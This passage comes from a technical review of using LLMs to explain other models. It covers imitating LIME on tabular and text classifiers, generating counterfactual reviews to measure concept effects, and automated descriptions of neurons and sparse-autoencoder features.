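For tabular data, the revised paper reports that GPT-4 performed similarly to a version of LIME limited to 16 copies, whereas the first version reported that GPT-4 did better. Both comparisons are less equal than they sound, because the limited LIME drew its own 16 copies while GPT-4 received 16 chosen from 10,000. Sixteen copies are also barely enough to fit 13 weights and a constant for the income data. A fairer test would give both methods the same randomly chosen copies. Random selection, which the first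 version describes as an alternative, would also remove the need to know the model's confidence in thousands of copies.

Giving GPT-4 more copies doesn't solve the problem. LIME improved as the number rose, but when the prompt contained many more than 16, GPT-4's agreement fell and it returned fewer usable answers. Kroeger and colleagues present the small prompt as a way to avoid the computation that existing methods require, but they report no running times or prices. For a small model on a bank's own computer, 1,000 runs and a linear regression take very little computation.

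### What imitating LIME shows

The Explain prompt produced the best results. Given four examples of LIME's rankings for the defendants model, GPT-4 scored 0.958 in rank agreement on logistic regression, compared with LIME's 1.000. On the income data, it scored 0.632 to LIME's 0.743. Its PGI scores for the neural networks were also close to LIME's on most datasets.

High agreement on logistic regression requires little understanding of the model. The order of the coefficients never changes, so the LIME rankings in the examples are nearly all alike, and GPT-4 can score well by repeating them. When GPT-4 imitated a gradient method on the income data, its feature agreement was 0.938 with a standard error of 0.000, which is what a fixed list would produce. The experiment should have included a baseline that copied a ranking from the prompt, to show how much GPT-4 added.

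For a neural network, the important features can differ from one person to the next. The Explain prompt contains no altered copies of the new input, so GPT-4 has no evidence about how the model behaves near it. Its explanation can only carry over the features that mattered for the people in the examples. If the bank's model based most decisions on credit history but rejected one applicant because of her debts, an imitation of LIME could easily miss the role of the debts.

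The first version suggested that LLMs could use their internal knowledge to improve on weaker methods, because their imitations of SHAP sometimes agreed better with the coefficients than SHAP did. But LLMs can apply little of that knowledge when every feature is named only by a letter. In the revised results, the imitations have higher rank agreement than SHAP on some datasets and lower on others, and an imperfect imitation can agree better with the coefficients by chance.

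### Finding important words in reviews

Kroeger and colleagues also tested classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative. Here the program removed random words from the review, and GPT-4 named the three most important words from a list of removals and their effects. PGI measured how much the output changed when the program removed the words that GPT-4 had named:

| Method | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
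|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.382 | 0.486 | 0.429 |
| LIME with 16 samples | 0.380 | 0.359 | 0.396 |
| GPT-4, Perturb | 0.300 | 0.332 | 0.409 |
| GPT-4, Perturb+Guide | 0.349 | 0.318 | 0.386 |
| Random words | 0.271 | 0.291 | 0.304 |

The paper highlights the Amazon reviews, where GPT-4 scored about 35% above random words, compared with 30% for LIME limited to 16 samples and 41% for full LIME. GPT-4's lead over the limited LIME is only 0.013, and each score has a standard error of about 0.04. The limited LIME scored higher than both GPT-4 prompts on Yelp and IMDb, and it had the better PGU on the Amazon reviews (0.171 against 0.222). GPT-4 could still find influential words, since it beat all six gradient-based methods on IMDb and Amazon.

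GPT-4's reasoning could still be wrong. For the sentence "It looked like a wonderful story", it ranked "it" as the most important word because removing the word had supposedly changed the output both times, but the data in its prompt showed that removing "it" alone had not changed the output. A reader who saw only the ranking and its explanation could not detect the error.

### Real feature names and newer models

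These experiments used models that are now several generations old. GPT-4 generally did better than GPT-3.5, and an early-2024 version of GPT-4 did better still on tabular data, so newer models might narrow the gap with LIME. Later evidence is less encouraging, though none of it repeats the original experiment exactly.

The closest is a test on linear additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Local Explanations for Linear Additive Models* (Menevse, Raza and colleagues, 2027), presented in July 2026, compared how well LLMs and LIME recovered those contributions. The LLMs did about as well as LIME when the prompt held few examples, but their performance levelled off or got worse as it held more, and they did not consistently recover the true contributions. This matters because the Perturb prompt assumes that the explained model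 is roughly linear near the input. *Towards Human-interpretable Explanation in Code Clone Detection using LLM-based Post Hoc Explainer* (2025) relies on a similar assumption when it asks an LLM which five lines of each code snippet explain a model's judgement that two snippets are duplicates.

Replacing the feature names with letters kept GPT-4 from answering from general knowledge about lending or crime, but it also removed information that any real user would have. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, object that anonymous features test how well an LLM ranks symbols rather than how well it explains a model in a real setting. They used two models, a logistic regression and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), and 24 named features from a consumer loan dataset, such as annual income and loan purpose.

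When the prompt contained the correct ranking, the LLMs copied it almost perfectly, with one misnamed feature in 3,000 replies. They did much worse when they had to produce the ranking from an applicant's record and predicted risk of default. This table gives the average share of the top four features that they identified, with no examples and with two:

| LLM | Logistic regression, none | Logistic regression, two | XGBoost, none | XGBoost, two |
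|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.199 | 0.515 | 0.214 | 0.383 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.064 | 0.415 | 0.233 | 0.321 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 0.182 | 0.102 | 0.204 |

Picking four features at random would give 0.167 on average, so without examples, two of the three LLMs did worse than chance on logistic regression. Their general knowledge of lending was a poor guide to which features this model used. Adding two examples helped, but some of the gain may again come from copying. One example for logistic regression listed annual income, the two credit scores and the loan's sub-grade, and the same four features are at the top of a sample ranking the paper prints for another applicant.

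The reference rankings have their own weaknesses. The two credit scores are the ends of a narrow range, such as 680 and 684, and a linear model can divide weight between such similar features almost arbitrarily. An LLM that left one out would score lower, though its explanation would hardly mislead anyone. Geng and colleagues also gave the LLMs no altered copies of the application, so their results show how badly LLMs guess from names and values but don't measure how well they would do with the Perturb prompt.

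A bank would probably use real feature names together with altered copies, but neither team tried that combination. The names might help an LLM interpret a few noisy examples, but they might also lead it to ignore examples that contradict its expectations, as LLMs sometimes did when researchers reversed the signs in a SHAP table. A test could use a model that has learned something odd, such as favouring applicants with more missed payments, and check whether the LLM reports it.

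*LIME-LLM* (Urs and Albert, 2026) uses an LLM for a different step, generating the altered sentences. LIME usually deletes words at random, which can leave broken sentences unlike any in the classifier's training data. In LIME-LLM, an LLM fills the gaps to produce one fluent sentence for each pattern of masked words.

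## Generating counterfactual texts to test a classifier

An LLM can fill gaps in a sentence, as in LIME-LLM, but it can also rewrite a whole text so that a researcher can test how a classifier would respond if the writer had expressed a different opinion. A program can make this kind of change to the loan applicant's record by replacing "poor" with "typical" in one column, but a restaurant review has no column for the service. Deleting "great" from "It is great for kids" removes the opinion without replacing it, and deleting "is" leaves the kind of broken sentence that LIME can produce.

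Researchers look for the smallest edit to a text that flips the classifier's label, which is a counterfactual explanation in Wachter and colleagues' sense. They also change a single concept, such as the reviewer's opinion of the food, and measure how much the classifier's output changes, whether or not the label flips.

### Polyjuice and other early generators

People can write counterfactual texts by hand, but each takes about four or five minutes, and writers overlook possibilities. They may think of "not great for kids" but miss "great for no one". To speed up the work, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, trained GPT-2 on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences, each labelled with one of eight codes for the kind of change, such as negation, insertion or deletion. Users can supply just a sentence, or add a code and mark where the change should go.

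The team wanted the new sentences to be close to the originals and fluent (grammatical and meaningful). A program used the original GPT-2 to score each new sentence and the one it was based on, and rejected the new one if its log-probability was more than 10 points lower. Crowd workers then judged whether sentences in a sample of the results seemed to be written by native speakers, and between 76% and 86% passed, depending on the dataset.

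Polyjuice generates sentences without using the classifier, which only helps to select among them afterwards, as the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out. MiCE, another early generator, uses the classifier sooner. According to *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022), MiCE hides some of the words, fills the gaps to suit the opposite label, and searches for the right number of words to hide while keeping track of the edits that changed the prediction. Both generators need training data, and *TIGTEC* (2023), which presents a rival method, argues that the example counterfactuals Polyjuice learns from don't exist for every classification task.

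### Asking an LLM for an edit that flips the label

A general-purpose LLM can generate counterfactual texts without examples of them. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) gave LLMs a text, the classifier's label for it and a different target label. In the guided version, the LLM first lists the words that caused the label, then changes as few of them as possible. In the direct version, it edits the text in one step. A program then runs the classifier on the new text.

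The LLM never sees how the classifier responds to altered copies, so its list of important words is a guess from general knowledge. A user who wanted an explanation would discard any edit that failed to flip the label. Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept the failures so that they could measure how often the method worked:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\bigl[f(x_i)\neq f(x_i')\bigr]\qquad \text{edit distance}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{lev}(x_i,x_i')}{\max(|x_i|,|x_i'|)}$$

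Here *f*(*x*) is the classifier's label for the original text and *f*(*x*′) is its label for the edited one. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match. The function lev counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Suppose an LLM changes "The staff were friendly and the room was clean" to "The staff were rude and the room was dirty". It has replaced two of the nine words, so the word-level edit distance is about 0.22.

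Bhattacharjee and colleagues estimated how similar the original and edited texts were in meaning, rather than measuring fluency. They used a sentence encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers. Similarity is a poor substitute for fluency because a garbled text can still be similar to the original, and an edit that reverses an opinion is supposed to change the meaning.

The classifiers were versions of DistilBERT, a small language model, trained separately for each task. One task was to label IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. Another, from the SNLI dataset, was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither.

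| Generator | IMDb: flip rate | IMDb: edit distance | IMDb: similarity | SNLI: flip rate | SNLI: edit distance | SNLI: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 79.6% | 0.04 | 0.99 | 74.4% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Polyjuice | 96.9% | 0.88 | 0.25 | 95.8% | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4, guided | 97.2% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 73.6% | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4, direct | 99.6% | 0.23 | 0.87 | 78.0% | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 99.6% | 0.56 | 0.72 | 79.4% | 0.16 | 0.90 |

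On film reviews, GPT-4 flipped about as many labels as Polyjuice with far smaller edits. But Polyjuice was trained on pairs of sentences, and film reviews are usually much longer. In Wu and colleagues' own test on single sentences, Polyjuice's edit distance was 0.25. On SNLI, where the texts are short, Polyjuice flipped more labels than any of the LLMs but changed more of the text. On news articles sorted into four topics, GPT-4o flipped the most labels (90.1%, compared with 72.6% for Polyjuice).

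A high flip rate is of little use without the edit distance. When asked directly, GPT-4o-mini flipped the classifier's label for every film review, but it rewrote most of the text to do so (an edit distance of 0.64). A reader comparing the two versions would struggle to tell which change had flipped the label.

The guided version generally keeps edits closer to the original, but its effect on the flip rate depends on the LLM. In an earlier paper, *Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2023), the LLM first named general qualities of the text, such as its tone, then listed the words, and then made the edit. With all three steps, GPT-3.5 flipped 86.4% of film reviews. The rate fell to 78.5% without the general qualities and to 59.2% when GPT-3.5 went straight to the edit. For text-davinci-003, an older model, all three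 rates were between 95% and 98%. In the later paper, GPT-4 did slightly better without guidance. All these LLMs are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

### What a flipped label verifies

If the classifier labels the edited text differently, the edit changed its decision. This is stronger evidence than an LLM's list of important words because it comes from the classifier's own output, but it applies only to that pair of texts.

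An edit that flips the label may be larger than necessary. In the hotel review, changing "friendly" to "rude" might have been enough, without also making the room dirty. A researcher can check by undoing the changes one at a time and rerunning the classifier. Ten changes have about a thousand combinations, which a small classifier can process quickly. Testing them all finds the smallest set of the LLM's changes that flips the label, but a different edit might be smaller still.

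The results for BAE suggest that many of the LLMs' edits were larger than necessary. BAE, an adversarial attack that replaces a few words to make a classifier fail, flipped the label of 79.6% of the film reviews with an average edit distance of only 0.04. However, its edits are meant to expose mistakes, since swapping one harmless word for another shouldn't change the label. Any good classifier should change its label when an LLM turns a glowing review into a hostile one.

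A flip rate near 100% on film reviews reveals little about how the classifier reached its decisions. The failures may be more informative. If a person would read the edited review as negative but the classifier still labels it positive, the edit has exposed a weakness in the classifier, yet the flip rate counts this as a failure by the LLM. To determine whether the LLM or the classifier failed, someone has to read the edited text and label it correctly.

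Wu and colleagues asked crowd workers to do this for Polyjuice's sentences, then used those whose correct label had changed as a contrast set, a test made of slightly altered examples. The classifiers' accuracy fell by 8.9 percentage points for sentiment, 19.3 for sentence pairs like those in SNLI, and 12.2 for recognising duplicate questions. Earlier contrast sets written by researchers had lowered accuracy by 9.8 points on average, so Polyjuice's sentences exposed comparable weaknesses with much less human effort.

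Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to avoid using the human labels. They asked LLMs to make each example harder while keeping its correct label the same, and assumed that the LLMs had succeeded. On SNLI, the classifier's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 57.4% on GPT-3.5's examples but only to 80.6% on GPT-4o's. These figures don't show whether GPT-3.5 wrote harder examples or accidentally changed the correct label more often.

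### Measuring the effect of one concept

A restaurant might want to know how much a classifier's rating of its reviews depends on the food and how much on the service. Comparing reviews that praise the food with reviews that criticise it would mix the two effects, because restaurants with bad food often have bad service too.

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, separate them by asking an LLM to change one concept and leave the others alone. The effect of the concept is the average change in the classifier's output:

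$$\text{effect}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f(\tilde{x}_i)-f(x_i)\bigr]$$

Now *f* is the classifier's score instead of its label, and *x̃* is the review after the LLM has changed the concept. Suppose three reviews praise both the food and the service, and a classifier gives each one a probability of being positive:

| Review | Original | Food made negative | Change | Service made negative | Change |
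|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.45 | **−0.35** | 0.65 | **−0.15** |

The food has more than twice the effect of the service. None of the service edits takes a review's score below 0.5, so a search for flipped labels would have missed the effect of the service. If real reviews that praised the food averaged 0.80 and those that criticised it averaged 0.25, comparing the two averages would have given an effect of −0.55 for the food.

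The LLM needs instructions on which concepts to hold fixed, and these depend on the causal relationships between the concepts. Gat and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste to an online doctor, who uses a classifier to suggest possible diseases. A bad cough can cause a sore throat. To measure the direct effect of the cough, the prompt instructs GPT-4 to make the cough milder and leave the other two symptoms unchanged. To measure its total effect, the prompt allows the sore throat to change as a result. GPT-4 made the throat better in one of the two published answers and left it unchanged in the other. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that an LLM may not make such changes as often as they would happen in reality.

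They also prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are "order-faithful", meaning that, on average, they rank one concept above another only if its true effect is larger. They show that an unobserved common cause can reverse the ranking for methods that only observe inputs and outputs. But the proof of order-faithfulness assumes that the errors in the approximate counterfactuals average out to zero. If an LLM regularly makes the service worse whenever it makes the food worse, the errors all go in the same direction and the guarantee no longer applies.

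### Comparing LLM edits with human edits

Testing these estimates requires reviews in which a person has changed only one concept. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) gave crowd workers 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked for versions with a different opinion of the food, service, ambience or noise. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The dataset has 15,089 texts, and five people labelled each one for the four concepts and gave it an overall rating.

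Abraham and colleagues used CEBaB to test existing concept-based explanation methods. Most could not beat a simple baseline that looks for another real review with the desired opinions and compares the classifier's output for that review with its output for the original.

Gat and colleagues used CEBaB to test several ways of producing the altered review. For each one, they calculated the change in a model's output with the human edit and with the method's substitute, then measured the distance between the two changes. If a human edit lowered a score by 0.50 and an LLM's edit lowered it by 0.44, the error would be 0.06. The models being explained gave probabilities for five star ratings, so the real errors combine three measures of distance between lists of numbers. These are the averages over five models and 24 kinds of change, such as making the service negative:

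| Source of the altered review | Error with one | Error with ten |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, three examples in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Gat and colleagues' matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Simple baseline from CEBaB | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the desired opinion | 0.66 | 0.54 |

ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had about half the error of a random review, even without examples. T5, a much smaller language model, did slightly better, but it was trained on edits collected for the same dataset. Each human edit is only one way to make the change. If ChatGPT wrote an equally good review in a different style and the classifier was sensitive to style, the difference would count as an error.

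Using ten altered reviews instead of one improved every method. Averaging reduces the effect of odd wording in any single edit, though it can't remove a mistake that the LLM makes every time.

### A cheaper substitute for new text

An LLM takes time to write each review, may be expensive to run, and may require sending private data to another company. Gat and colleagues' matching method avoids these problems by using existing reviews. To estimate how better service would change the classifier's output for the lobster review, it looks for a real review that praises the service but otherwise resembles the original.

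The method uses an LLM only during training. ChatGPT writes two kinds of edit for each training review, one that changes the chosen concept and one that wrongly changes another. An encoder learns to place each review close to its correct edits and to real reviews with the same opinions on the remaining concepts, and away from the wrong edits and unsuitable real reviews. To explain a new prediction, a program encodes the review and picks the nearest candidate with the desired opinion.

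Explaining one prediction took 0.03 seconds with matching and about 2.5 seconds with ChatGPT. For 100 predictions, matching took 0.27 seconds and ChatGPT about 250 seconds, hence the paper's claim that matching is up to 1,000 times faster. ChatGPT took 100 times as long for 100 predictions as for one, so sending several requests at once would narrow the gap.

Matching was considerably less accurate, with an error of 0.52 against 0.32 for ChatGPT without examples. Most of the problem was a shortage of suitable reviews. When the researchers added the human edits to the candidates, the error fell to 0.09, so the encoder could recognise the right review when it was available. A restaurant chain with millions of reviews might find better matches than the researchers could in their small collection.

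### Checking that only one concept changed

Running the classifier can't show whether an LLM changed only the intended concept. Suppose the first review in the invented example reads "The food was superb and the waiter couldn't do enough for us." An LLM asked to criticise the food might write "The food was bland and the waiter ignored us." If the score dropped from 0.90 to 0.20, the method would attribute the whole drop of 0.70 to the food. An edit to the food alone would also have flipped the label, but it would have lowered the score by only 0.50.

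Other models can detect some of these mistakes. While training their encoder, Gat and colleagues used a separate classifier for each concept and discarded ChatGPT's edits if a concept that should have stayed the same appeared to change. Skipping this step made little difference with the usual candidates, but when the candidates included faulty edits, one of the three error measures rose from 0.70 to 0.77 because the encoder chose those edits more often. The same check could screen edits that an LLM writes at the time of explanation, but it covers only the listed concepts, so it would not detect that a review had also become longer or more sarcastic.

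Some concepts are hard to isolate even in principle. For a second benchmark, Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite political tweets so that they seemed to come from people of different ages, genders and jobs. One tweet about feminism, rewritten as if by a teenage girl, began with "OMG, like, I totally". That edit measures how a classifier responds to a stereotype of teenage girls' writing, which may differ from how it responds to their actual writing.

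GPT-4 also labelled 64.8% of the tweets in this benchmark as neutral, whereas people had labelled only 25.5% of the originals that way. Gat and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4's tendency to choose "neutral", but the rewriting may also have weakened some of the opinions. ChatGPT's edits again produced smaller errors than matching. However, GPT-4 had also written the reference edits, so this result partly reflects how similarly two LLMs from the same company write.

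### Feasible changes to texts and tables

For tabular data, a program can make the altered copy without an LLM, and the harder problem is judging whether the change could happen. A bank's model will score the record of a 24-year-old with 20 years in the same job, although no such person exists. It will also score a copy of an application with the applicant's age lowered by ten years. That record is possible, but the change is useless as advice because the applicant can't become younger.

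Recent evaluations have started to measure feasibility directly. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses ratings from 206 people, who scored 30 counterfactual scenarios on eight qualities, including feasibility, completeness and overall satisfaction. Conventional algorithms generated the scenarios from tabular data on subjects such as income and diabetes, and the researchers altered some of them to widen the range of quality. *iFlip* (2026), which describes a method for improving counterfactual texts through repeated feedback, uses an LLM to rate feasibility from 1 to 6. Its prompt defines feasibility as how practical and realistic the suggested actions are. That definition suits loan applications better than restaurant reviews, where a counterfactual doesn't suggest any action to the writer.

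Researchers can measure minimality exactly in tables, which they can't do in text. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) uses small datasets that contain every combination of the feature values. The researchers collect a model's prediction for every record, find the record closest to the original that gets a different prediction, and compare it with the counterfactual that an LLM proposed. They tested LLMs on their own predictions, but the design would work equally well for an LLM that proposed changes to the inputs to the bank's model. With many features or finely divided values, though, there are soon too many combinations to check.

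Another solution is to choose counterfactuals from existing records, as Gat and colleagues' matching method does with reviews. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which also studies LLMs explaining themselves, does this for tabular data. For other kinds of data, it instructs an LLM to write counterfactuals that are possible. A real record is certain to be possible, but it may differ from the applicant's in several ways. An LLM can propose a smaller change, and the bank can run its model to see whether the decision flips, but someone still has to judge whether the applicant could make that change.

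## Describing neurons and internal features in words

Altering a restaurant review shows how a classifier's output changes, but not what happens inside the classifier. A neural network computes its output using many small units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number called an activation for every piece of the input. In a language model, these pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A neuron with high activations on "Wednesday" and "Friday" and low activations everywhere else may detect days of the week.

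Researchers used to work out what a neuron responds to by reading examples for one neuron at a time, which is too slow for a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons. An LLM can read the examples and write the description instead. Later work applies the same idea to features, which are patterns of activation spread across many neurons. The most recent systems take the explained model's activations directly as input, instead of examples.

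### GPT-4 describes the neurons of GPT-2

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model. For each neuron, GPT-4 reads excerpts of text on which the neuron was active, then writes a short description of what the neuron detects. The prompt puts each token on a separate line, followed by the neuron's activation on it, according to EleutherAI, a research group that later built its own version of the method.

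The next step tests the description. GPT-4 receives it along with some text, but without the activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. Bills and colleagues call this simulation. A program then calculates the correlation between the actual activations *a* and the simulated ones *s*:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t(s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

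Here is an invented example with five tokens and two possible descriptions of the same neuron:

| | Choir | meets | on | Wednesday | evening | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 5 | |
| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Predicted from "days and times of day" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 0.99 |

The first score is 60 ÷ √(62 × 80), and the second is 66 ÷ √(62 × 72). "Days of the week" loses points because it gives no reason to expect activity on "evening". A score of 1 means the predictions are exactly proportional to the activations, and a score near 0 means they are no help.

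GPT-4 both writes the description and tests it, much as GPT-4o both wrote and graded narratives in Explingo. But Explingo's accuracy grade was an LLM's judgement, whereas this score depends on activations recorded from GPT-2, so GPT-4 can't raise it by rating its own description highly.

Very few neurons scored well. When it announced the study, OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, which it takes to mean that the description accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activity. A later count put the number at about 1,700. Both figures are well under 1% of the neurons, and OpenAI acknowledges that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly and that most of the well-described neurons "are not very interesting". Scores were also lower when the model being explained was larger.

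Some of the failures were due to GPT-4, since people wrote better descriptions, and scores rose when GPT-4 had to think of counterexamples and revise its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Other neurons may have no good short description. Many are polysemantic, meaning they are active on several unrelated things. Neuronpedia, a public website of such descriptions, lists two for one neuron in a small version of GPT-2. GPT-4 Turbo described it as detecting words for "personal names or locations", while GPT-5 described it as detecting one particular basketball player and runs of repeated numerals. Neither description has a score, so a visitor can't tell which is better, or whether each captures part of what the neuron does.

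### False positives, false negatives and weak effects

A high score is also weaker evidence than it looks. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that each neuron's score came from only ten excerpts, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. They give the example of a neuron that is active on "2000" but not "2001", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", five random excerpts will include it only about 0.5% of the time, so the false half of the description will usually not lower the score.

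The choir example shows how much such an error can affect the score when the test text exposes it. Suppose the neuron does not activate on "Thursday", and the test adds a second five-token excerpt. If that excerpt comes from a recipe and all actual and predicted activations are zero, the explanation "days of the week" still scores 0.86. If it contains "Thursday", with a predicted activation of 10 and an actual one of 0, the score falls to 0.52.

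Huang and colleagues went looking for such cases. They took 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and tested each description in two ways. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description, put each into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron was active. To find false negatives, they searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron was active and asked GPT-3.5 whether those tokens fitted the description. These are three of their examples:

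| Description | Active, as described | Silent, though it fits | Active, though it doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" | In a sentence about Philadelphia |
| Four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" | In a sentence about revamping a website |
| Reflexive pronouns | "themselves" | "herself" | In a sentence about a doorknob |

On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the phrases on which the neurons were active (recall). Random pairings of neurons and descriptions scored zero, so the descriptions were informative. But these neurons were the best-described 0.6%, and even among them, a higher GPT-4 score did not go with better precision and recall (correlation −0.1).

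Huang and colleagues set a stricter test than Bills and colleagues had. They counted any activation above zero, so a weak response mattered as much as a strong one, whereas OpenAI's claim concerned each neuron's strongest activity. The stricter test is still reasonable, because someone who reads the explanation "days of the week" may expect the neuron to activate on the word "Thursday".

A neuron can also detect something without affecting what the model writes. To test this, Huang and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on one prompt while replacing some neurons' activations with those from another prompt. If those neurons represent the year, giving them their activations from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2001". They tried similar swaps with numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. They selected neurons by the scores of the relevant descriptions,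 by how closely the neurons' activations followed the relevant words, or at random.

Neurons with high-scoring descriptions had about as much effect as random ones on every task except those with numbers. Neurons chosen by their activations had a much larger effect. Changing a single neuron never produced the expected answer, and even the smaller groups that worked contained hundreds of neurons. An engineer who used GPT-4's descriptions to choose which neurons to edit would therefore do little better than one who chose at random. Part of the problem is describing individual neurons at all, since a neuron can have a correct description and still have little effect.

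The descriptions can also be ambiguous. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to", and similar wording in "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear whether the description covers pizza toppings, Italian food or both. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better for writing descriptions where the stakes are high.

### Sparse features and cheaper scoring

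If one neuron takes part in several concepts and one concept is spread over many neurons, researchers need a different unit to describe. A sparse autoencoder provides one. It is a small network that learns to rebuild the explained model's activations from a much longer list of features, only a few of which may be active at once:

$$\mathbf{x}\approx \mathbf{b}+\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the list of the model's activations for one token, *f*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, **d**ᵢ is that feature's fixed pattern of activations, and **b** is a constant. For any token, nearly all the strengths are zero, which makes each feature more likely to represent a single concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that such features scored higher than its baselines on OpenAI's test, even when the test used only random excerpts.

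The cost of describing features is a serious problem because there are so many of them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes an autoencoder trained on GPT-4's activations with 16 million features, about 50 times the number of neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) presents a cheaper pipeline. Its explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, reads 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens between double angle brackets. These descriptions cost about $200 per million features.

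Simulation took the most compute, since it predicts a strength for every token. Paulo and colleagues reasoned that a feature is inactive almost everywhere, so a good description mainly has to separate the text that activates it from the text that doesn't. They replaced simulation with simpler tasks. In detection, an LLM reads the description and several excerpts and predicts which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the LLM judges whether the right tokens are marked in each excerpt. For the choir neuron, it should accept a mark on "Wednesday" and reject one on "meets". Two other methods don't ask an LLM for a judgment. Surprisal scoring measures whether the description makes the activating text easier for a language model to predict, and embedding scoring uses a text encoder to measure how similar the description and the excerpt are.

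| Method | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | not given | 0.34 |

The first three costs are for Llama 70B as the scorer. The human ratings covered only 81 descriptions, so the small differences between fuzzing, simulation and detection may not be reliable. But fuzzing and detection are clearly no worse than simulation for their price. Descriptions of sparse features scored significantly higher than descriptions of neurons, and using a larger explainer than Llama 70B helped little.

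Paulo and colleagues also found that an explainer given only the excerpts with the strongest activations, the usual choice, writes a precise description that fails on weaker ones. With excerpts from the whole range, the description can become too broad to be useful. Earlier tests missed the first problem because they also relied on the strongest activations.

Detection checks for false positives as well as false negatives, which answers part of Huang and colleagues' criticism. How well it does so depends on the excerpts that don't activate the feature. If these excerpts come from random text, few will mention a day of the week, so detection will usually miss the error in a description that wrongly includes Thursday. Paulo and colleagues say that how these excerpts are selected needs more work.

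Another measure, intervention scoring, was developed in response to the evidence of weak effects. A program strengthens one feature while the explained model writes, and a language model then judges how much more likely the resulting text makes the feature's description. One feature made the model write words about reputation, though the text that activated it had no simple pattern and its ordinary description got a detection score of only 0.6. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A feature that seems hard to describe may therefore have a clear effect on the output.

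### MAIA: an agent that designs its own experiments

In all these methods, the explainer receives preselected examples and makes one attempt. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an explainer that runs its own experiments. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, to study image-recognition networks. It writes short Python programs that call tools, including one that finds the 15 real photographs that activate a neuron most, one that generates images from a written prompt, and one that edits existing images. MAIA then uses the neuron's activation on each image to choose its next experiment.

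If the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly all show dogs in bow ties, the neuron might detect dogs, bow ties or the combination. A fixed set of photographs might never distinguish these possibilities, because it contains whatever combinations are common in the dataset. MAIA can generate images of a child in a bow tie and a dog without one, then compare the activations.

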